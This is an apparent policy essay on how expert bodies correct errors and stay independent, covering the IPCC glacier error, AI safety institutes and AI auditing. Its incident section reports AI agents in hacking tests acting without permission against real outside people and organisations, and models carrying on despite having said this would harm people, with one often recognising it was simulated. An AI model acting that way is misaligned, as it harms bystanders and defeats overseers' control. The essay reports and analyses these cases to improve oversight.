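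In November 2009 the Indian environment ministry released a paper by the geologist V. K. Raina, who saw no sign that Himalayan glaciers were retreating abnormally. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Raina's paper had weaknesses, but checking the IPCC's claim that the glaciers could disappear by 2035 against its source would have taken an afternoon. On 20 January 2010, three days after a *Sunday Times* article about the claim, the IPCC's leaders admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and said they regretted it. Pachauri told *The Guardian* that nobody could expect him to be personally responsible for every word of a 3,000-page report. That was fair, but the IPCC had no set procedure for anyone else to follow when an outsider reported an error.

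### What the IPCC changed

In March 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review how the panel worked. The council's committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that August. It judged the assessment process successful overall but criticised the panel's slow response to errors. It also thought authors needed a better way to handle reviewers' comments. The 2007 report had attracted about 90,000 of them.

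| The council's recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the review editors, so that authors answer the important comments | Revised its guidance for editors and authors |
| Adopt a strict conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted one in 2011 |
| Set up an executive committee that includes outsiders | Set one up in 2011, without outsiders |
| Limit the chair to a single assessment | Adopted this for later chairs; Pachauri stayed until 2015 |
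| Plan for quick, considered responses to criticism | Adopted a communications strategy in 2012 |

The IPCC also adopted a written protocol for errors in 2011. It covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time, so nobody can use it to reopen an old report because of newer research. The WHO and the CDC could have used that distinction between avoidable mistakes and new evidence when they reversed their pandemic advice.

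### Did the glacier error cost the IPCC trust?

Pollsters seem not to have tracked trust in the IPCC itself, and the error became news two months after hackers released climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia. In a BBC poll, the share of British adults who thought climate change was happening fell from 83% in November 2009 to 75% in February 2010. Of those who had heard about flaws in the science, 73% said the stories had not changed their view of the risks, though self-reports like these are weak evidence.

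American surveys suggest little lasting damage. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues at Yale and George Mason universities found that the share of Americans who believed in global warming fell from 71% in 2008 to 57% just before the IPCC's admission, then rose to 61% by June 2010. In a poll that June led by Jon Krosnick of Stanford University, 71% trusted environmental scientists at least a moderate amount, and Krosnick found no decline. Most Americans had probably never heard of the 2035 claim. The error mattered more because politicians and commentators who already opposed the panel could use it against the panel, much as opponents later used the early mask advice.

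### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing for hacking ability acted without permission against real people and organisations outside the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the most serious attempts failed and that the institute's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. The following sequence comes from the institute's account and its later posts.

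| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The unauthorised activity begins |
| 28 July | Security staff notice unusual data transfers; the institute stops the tests within about an hour |
| 4 August | It publishes a summary and a technical report; it also pauses its highest-risk cyber tests |
| 1 October | It announces new safeguards and resumes most testing |
| 23 October | It publishes a further investigation of the models' behaviour |

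The institute reacted quickly once it learned of the activity, but by then it had gone on for up to three days. The institute found out through general security monitoring because nobody had built a way to monitor the test as it ran.

UK AISI told the public within a week of detection, which was fast, and its disclosure was fairly full. It counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gave the number of runs for each model, so readers could look at the models separately instead of relying on the pooled rate, and see that nine of the ten runs with unauthorised actions were Mythos 5's.

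The institute admitted several faults. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access without telling them what they must not do there, and it had set up some tasks wrongly, which made them look impossible to solve as intended. It conceded that it had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome, an admission that an organisation trying to protect its reputation would have been tempted to leave out.

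Other parts of the report are more defensive. The institute wrote that it existed to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour, "surfacing it in a controlled evaluation". But the evaluation was not very controlled, because its agents reached uninvolved people. The institute had set out to measure hacking ability and discovered the other behaviour through an alarm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the nine runs as having "impacted real people and organizations", which is less reassuring but compatible with finding no serious harm.

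### The safeguards and the second investigation

UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made the three changes it promised in August. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reconsidered how it designs them. The October post also said that some work remained. Because the institute had listed its promises in August, readers could check the post against them.

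The investigation of 23 October was mostly about the models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations without internet access and compared the models' actions with their answers when questioned. Mythos 5 often carried on in situations where, when asked directly, it had said that doing so would harm real people. Six of the seven models compared showed this inconsistency. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it so often recognised that it was in a simulation, and published that limitation.

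This research is useful, but Järviniemi and colleagues, who work for the institute, chose not to examine its security. Their findings help to explain why Mythos 5 behaved badly, not why managers gave it internet access without live monitoring. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) itself states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

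### What the institute withheld and who checked it

The institute redacted identifying details of the people the agents had approached, and did not release the full transcripts. A few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read unredacted versions, and a larger group could read redacted ones. Bystanders have a strong claim to privacy, and publication might help someone copy the agents' methods. But without the full transcripts, outsiders cannot check whether the institute counted every unauthorised action.

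Anthropic's experience shows that a careful first count of incidents can be wrong. On 30 July it disclosed three earlier incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests run with a different evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. It discovered the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an outside reviewer that had not yet started its review, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. UK AISI has promised to audit its own past tests and may also find cases it missed.

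UK AISI announced in August that it intended METR to carry out an independent review, though the two had not agreed the scope. In October Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that the institute was sharing the transcripts with METR. On 25 November, almost four months after the incident, the list of posts on the institute's website included no such review. A review of the transcripts could also cover only the models' behaviour and not the institute's decisions. The NCSC gave valuable help, but it is part of the same government as the institute.

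METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how a reviewer can handle confidential information. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the company's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Similar terms would suit a review of UK AISI.

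### Critics and developers

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote "It happened again" on 5 August, adding that this time the government's own institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. That theory fits poorly with a report in which the institute lists its own errors, but an outside review would answer it better than another statement from the institute. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

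Other evaluators had made similar mistakes. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, attributes most of its own problems to controls on internet access. It argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. This is a good defence of UK AISI's decision to allow access, but not of allowing it without live monitoring.

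OpenAI thanked the institute for identifying the activity and sharing details, and said it looked forward to working with it again. According to Paubox, a company that sells secure email, OpenAI also promised to review its procedures for outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its model's behaviour severe. Anthropic's assessment is more persuasive than the institute's own criticism of the model, because Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test.

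So far, UK AISI doesn't appear to have lost access because of its candour. But the developers were in a weak position to complain, since both had recently disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic also paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks after its July disclosure, Reuters reported. An institute that depends on voluntary access might fear a longer pause the next time it admits an error.

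### Does prompt self-correction protect credibility?

Experiments suggest that people react better when an expert admits an error than when somebody else exposes it. Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme (2016) had people read a science blog post with a flaw in it. Readers thought the blogger had more integrity and benevolence if he pointed out the flaw himself than if another expert did, but admitting it did not protect his reputation for expertise. Marlene Altenmüller and colleagues (2021) found that the public had more trust in researchers who criticised their own earlier work and said they would do better.

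Real careers show a similar pattern. Susan Feng Lu and colleagues (2013) studied how a retraction affected citations to the scientists' earlier papers. Citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to similar papers by others, but there was no such loss when the scientists had reported the error themselves. Some of that difference must come from the kind of error, since people who commit fraud seldom report it.

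However, Jacob Freitag and colleagues (2023) found that corrections by news organisations on social media made readers' beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. The results are compatible because Freitag's experiment compared a correction with silence, while Hendriks and colleagues compared an admission with exposure by someone else. Admitting an error therefore helps trust most when the error would have come out anyway.

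A testing body can't assume its errors will stay hidden. In the July case, the developers, the platform the agents had used and the people they had approached could all have made the incident public first. Even if an error would never come to light, people may be relying on the wrong result. O'Neill's standard would require the institute to correct the error and accept the consequences.

Experts may also expect a worse reaction than they get. Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg (2015) found that scientists overestimated how much a failed replication would hurt their reputation, and that admitting an error did less damage than they feared. However, none of this research followed a government body over several years, and one well-handled admission would probably not make up for a second incident of the same kind.

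### A correction procedure

The institute should start with a public log of every correction to its published work and every serious failure in its testing. Each entry would give the date, what was wrong, whether any conclusion changed, and whether the cause was an avoidable mistake or new evidence. The original text should stay online with a link to the entry. The WHO's unannounced edits would have looked much less suspicious in such a log. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page already lists the July incident, but outsiders have to work from public accounts, and the page gives the start date as 26 July, a day later than the institute does.

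One named official should own the log. The IPCC's review editors show that giving someone the job isn't enough, so the owner needs the power to demand an answer from the authors and to delay publication until they give one. The owner should not have worked on the test in question. Anyone should be able to report an error and get a reply. That includes developers, who know their models best but have an interest in disputing bad results.

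The deadline should depend on how serious the error is. UK AISI has shown that an institute can publish a first account of even a complicated incident within a week. The other limits here are suggestions.

| | Minor error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A wrong figure that leaves the conclusion intact | A wrong conclusion, or a test that affects outsiders |
| First notice | In the log within ten working days | Public within seven days, after warning those affected |
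| Investigation | By the log's owner | By the owner, then by an outside reviewer |
| Follow-up | None needed | Dated list of fixes; outside review published within six months |

A first notice written in a week will often be incomplete, so the institute should state in the notice what it has not yet checked. If the institute withholds a detail for security reasons, it should say so in the entry and show the detail to the outside reviewer.

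The institute should agree on the terms of outside review before it needs one, because after an incident it will have strong reasons to prefer a narrow scope. The terms should cover management decisions as well as the models, and let the reviewer choose what to examine and publish the findings without the institute's approval, subject only to redactions of the kind METR negotiated. The institute should also publish the whole review, unlike the CDC, which at first released only parts of its 2022 review.

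All this takes staff time, and O'Neill's warning about paperwork applies, so most entries should be a few lines long. On 25 November, the July entry might have read: "Agents in a cyber test acted against people outside it. We had allowed open internet access without live monitoring. Those affected have been contacted. We finished the first phase of fixes on 1 October. The outside review has not yet been published."

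## How independent are AI safety institutes, and what would protect them?

An institute can publish its corrections only if its government lets it publish. In June 2026 the Trump administration told the US centre to stop issuing reports on the models it tests. By November it had not resumed them and had no permanent director. UK AISI has more money and publishes often, but in September a request from the White House interrupted its early access to new American models. Both institutes also rely on the developers they test, for access and for some of their senior staff.

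### The US centre and the White House

The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). In her year there, she reached the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at both companies, to run the centre. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he lasted four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. ABC News reported that the head of NIST was still filling in as director in November.

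There are two accounts of why Burns left. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department thanked him and said it had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a *Washington Post* report that the White House had just realised he had worked for Anthropic.

Recent work for a developer is a good reason to ask questions about someone who will test its models, but the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier that year, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The reported objection to Burns did not extend to his time at OpenAI. If the department had published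 a rule on hiring from developers, outsiders could have checked whether it was managing a conflict of interest or punishing a company.

On 9 June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, according to Gizmodo's summary, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had ordered the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed a week earlier. The officials feared that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The executive order set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, run by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber defence agency.

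It makes sense to keep secret the details of how a powerful new model breaks into computers, but much less sense to keep everything the centre produces secret. Its DeepSeek reports, for instance, covered models that anyone can download and attack. Republican senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised those reports for helping American businesses avoid unsafe models, and asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". A White House spokeswoman had told the *Journal* that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but that doesn't explain why the centre had to stop publishing.

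The White House has also taken a larger part in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and the president's science policy director Michael Kratsios to help manage the centre. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Cairncross and Kratsios. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

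There is a decent case for this arrangement, because an independent adviser can be useless if nobody in power listens to it. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions about AI. Other supporters think that closeness could bring the centre prominence and money, both of which it needs with $10 million a year.

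The Associated Press reported in the same story that some critics worry the government might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No one has reported an altered finding, but outsiders can't check for one because the centre has stopped publishing its findings. Its closeness to the government would be easier to defend if it still published reports that people could compare with the White House's statements about them.

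The rules for testing are secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents.

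### UK AISI and the 17 days without access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no more legal independence than the US centre, because it has always been part of a department that answers to ministers. It describes itself as "in the heart of the UK government". In mid-2026 its website listed Jade Leung as chief technology officer. She was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. That double role gets test results to the top of government quickly, but makes it harder to distinguish the institute's evidence from the government's policy.

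The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. This is a good reason to have a state laboratory, but the laboratory doesn't need to be under a minister's direct control. Britain already trusts some legally independent officials with secrets, such as the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who inspects how the intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers.

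So far British ministers seem to have let the institute work fairly freely. It published its own failings in August 2026, and the Prime Minister released its directors' warning letter the day after they sent it. But a Prime Minister who disliked the letter could have kept it private.

The clearest interference with UK AISI came from the US government. On 24 September 2026, *Politico* reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The administration's reason, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models. A senior official told *Politico* that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

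Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that the model was available only to some American organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the gap at 17 days.

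Seventeen days can matter a lot in this work because the June executive order asks developers to give the American government access up to 30 days before a wider release. If American testers used all of that time and British testers had to wait for them, the British would be unable to test the model before its release. The administration had a fair point about fixing American systems first, but British testers might have found weaknesses the Americans had missed.

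### Access and staff

When access is voluntary, the developer decides which institutes see a model and for how long. An institute might soften its findings to keep that access. The record doesn't show UK AISI doing this, since it attributed most of the unauthorised actions in its July tests to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and published a second unflattering study in October.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 within weeks of the first report. The White House request is a much better explanation than retaliation, and Anthropic later published its own harsh assessment of Mythos 5. Still, a suspicious reader could see the decision as punishment for the report. Giving the institute a legal right to test the models would remove that doubt.

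People also move between the institutes and the developers. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's senior staff included Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team. They also included a chief scientist and a research director who between them had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the American institute. Nobody has shown that any of them favoured a developer.

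An institute that hired nobody from the industry would be short of people who know how the models work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count attracting such people on lower pay among UK AISI's successes. Testers who hope to work for a developer next year pose a harder problem, because they have no tie to disclose yet and may judge a model leniently without noticing.

### Who paid for FrontierMath?

Independent evaluators do not answer to ministers, but they still need funding. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems. It kept most of them private so that developers could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported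 the work.

OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known this. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote in January 2025, "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." He said the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder until around the launch of o3. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back to check.

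Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced in December. OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch noted that the two tests also used different sets of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But readers in December couldn't judge the 25%, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and held most of the answers. Epoch could have taken the same money but named OpenAI as the funder on the first page and kept the solutions from the company.

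### The OpenAI dismissals and the UN panel

METR has avoided Epoch's problem by not charging developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. It still relies on people inside the companies for information. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

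The three accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. In a letter, they said they feared its messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on the subject. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers sent. OpenAI is entitled to rules about confidential information, and someone can break those rules while doing useful work. But outside evaluators learn a lot from staff who know which tests the company skipped or which results were surprising. If those staff think they could be fired for emailing METR, METR will learn less, even if its funding creates no conflict of interest. The law gives them limited protection. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people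 inside their company, but it doesn't list private evaluators among the protected recipients.

Scientific panels have a milder form of the same problem. In September 2026 *Byline Times*, a British newspaper, reported on conflicts of interest in the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and UN rules require them to disclose conflicts. After the swine flu affair, the head of the WHO's review thought disclosure was not enough for experts whose judgment shapes policy. But the UN panel summarises research and does not approve products. Full public disclosure would probably be enough for most of that work, if members also did not work on passages about companies that pay them.

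### Protection from governments

The most obvious remedy is to set up the institute by law, so that a minister can't rename, move or silence it with a memo. Britain did this in 2011 for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic forecasts. The law gives the office complete discretion over how it does its work, and the Treasury needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its chair.

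Ministers can still bypass such a body. In September 2022, Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without requesting a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. The law could not prevent this, but it made the missing forecast conspicuous, and investors noticed. An AI safety institute might get similar protection from a duty to test every major model, which would make a missing report noticeable.

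Fixed terms have a poor record of protecting agency directors in the United States. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the unemployment figures, has a four-year term. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours of a weak jobs report, and accused her without evidence of rigging it. The law allowed this because it sets the term at four years "unless sooner removed". Senate confirmation did not protect Susan Monarez either, who was the first CDC director to go through it, according to Michigan Public. She lost the job within a month.

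Congress could once have protected the institute's director by forbidding a president to dismiss them without good cause. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* has made such protection much harder to provide. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without alleging inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds the law allowed. A 1935 precedent had upheld that law. The Court sided with Trump, whose lawyers argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him.

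The US centre's director never had such protection, but the decision removed the best-known American model for providing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) predicts that the decision will erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. Lawyers could argue that Congress may still protect the head of a body that only tests and advises, because such a body doesn't exercise executive power, but I wouldn't rely on that argument when designing an institute.

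Congress could also put the testers in its own branch of government. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, serves a 15-year term, and the president can't cut it short. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so a testing body of this kind could never order a developer to do anything. But an AI safety institute doesn't give orders anyway. The larger risk is that a new majority in Congress could close it, as happened to the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

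*Slaughter* also leaves Congress free to require an agency to publish specific information, which may protect the agency more than job security does. After McEntarfer's dismissal, the jobs figures kept coming out under an acting commissioner. The US centre also has an acting director, but no law requires it to report anything. In Britain, the Food Standards Agency has a legal power to publish its advice to ministers, though it must weigh confidentiality first.

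The national security exception weakens any right to publish because it could cover nearly everything an AI safety institute does. The Prime Minister may leave sensitive passages out of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's annual report, but must tell Parliament whether anything is missing. A similar rule could limit the exception for AI safety institutes by requiring them to publish at least the name of each model they tested, the date, and the name of the official who withheld the rest.

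### Protection from developers

None of this gives an institute access to a developer's systems. The strongest precedent for legal access is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand the technical access it needs. In the United States, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

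British ministers have been less keen on binding powers. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether UK AISI would get them, the government replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That may be right for most systems, but models still in testing aren't yet in use, so the reply doesn't cover the models the institute most needs to see.

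A British law would also have limits that a European or American one might not. It could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would be hard to enforce for an unreleased model on a server in California. Had it been in force in September 2026, Anthropic would have had to choose between a British legal duty and an American request, and would probably have followed the American request. Compulsion might also lead developers to give the institute less informal help than they do now. The law would be most useful if it set minimum requirements and developers continued to cooperate voluntarily beyond them.

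Funding is easier to fix. The board that oversees American company auditors gets most of its income from a compulsory levy on listed companies, so it doesn't have to please the White House to pay its staff. But a levy can make an agency dependent on the industry that pays it. The FDA gets nearly half its budget from fees on the industries it regulates, and every five years it negotiates with drug companies over how fast it will review their products. An AI levy should therefore be compulsory and set by a formula written into law, and developers should have no say over the work it funds. The Federation of American Scientists instead proposes an opt-in fee, which Congress might find easier to pass, but a developer unhappy with its auditor could presumably opt out.

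The usual remedy for staff is a cooling-off period, during which someone who has moved between overseeing companies and working for them may not deal with their old or new employer. American law makes an accounting firm wait a year before it can audit a company whose finance chief came from the firm's audit team. Federal employees already have to stay out of matters that affect companies they own shares in or are negotiating a job with.

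Long bans would seriously hurt recruitment in a field with so few specialists. If UK AISI had barred everyone who had worked for a leading developer in the previous five years, it could have struggled to fill its senior posts. A lighter rule would provide most of the benefit. New staff would sell their shares and stay out of tests of their former employer's models for a year, and leavers would wait six months or a year before joining a developer whose models they had tested. The institute would need to pay people during that wait, or the best candidates would join the developers instead. A published rule would also have given the Commerce Department a better reason to cite in the Burns case than a change of direction.

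### Who should choose the auditor?

Stopping companies from choosing their own auditors is the remedy with the best experimental support. The Federation of American Scientists points out that AI safety claims now rest on tests by the developers or by firms the developers select. It wants Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect the fees and assign a firm to each audit.

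Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried something close to this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that many of these auditors gave readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of the 473 factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

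The researchers made all these changes together, so random assignment may not explain most of the improvement. The repeat measurements matter too, and they are harder to copy in AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions a second time, but two competent teams can test the same model and disagree because one of them found a better prompt. There are also far fewer AI auditors than pollution auditors. Random assignment won't achieve much if only four firms can do the work and two of them sell other services to the developer.

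The proposal also has a political weakness. Its case for private auditors is partly that *Slaughter* has exposed federal agencies to partisan pressure. But the clearinghouse would itself be federal, so a president could presumably dismiss its head and press the next one to favour friendly auditors. A published lottery would at least make this easier to spot, because rigging a draw is harder to hide than privately influencing who gets a contract.

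### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

The first large trial of outside AI auditing in the United States will start without most of these protections. On 29 September 2026, leading developers and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before those standards are set.

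Trump called the approach "tremendous self-policing". As of November, ABC News reported, his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

Auditors may still learn more than a state institute does. A company might show its own contractor internal documents and half-trained models that it would never send to a government. Congress would also have needed many months to pass a law. But companies that hire their auditors can replace them. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, income it could have lost by challenging the company.

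The six companies could put much of the missing protection into the contracts they are now signing. These terms are suggestions.

| Question about the contract | Weak answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who picked the auditor? | The executives whose work it will check | Independent directors, or a draw among qualified firms |
| Can the company end the contract early? | Yes, at any time | Only with public reasons, and the auditor may reply |
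| What can the auditor see? | Documents that managers select | Any relevant record, and private interviews with staff |
| Who decides what to publish? | The company | The auditor, apart from marked security redactions |
| What else does the auditor sell to the company? | Testing tools or consultancy | Nothing |

The term on early dismissal would be the easiest to adopt, because companies listed on American stock exchanges already follow a similar rule for their financial auditors. A company that changes auditors must tell investors within four business days and disclose any recent serious disagreements with the former one. After the dispute at OpenAI, the private interviews may be the hardest term to get right. Employees will need a written promise that they won't be dismissed for answering the auditor's questions.
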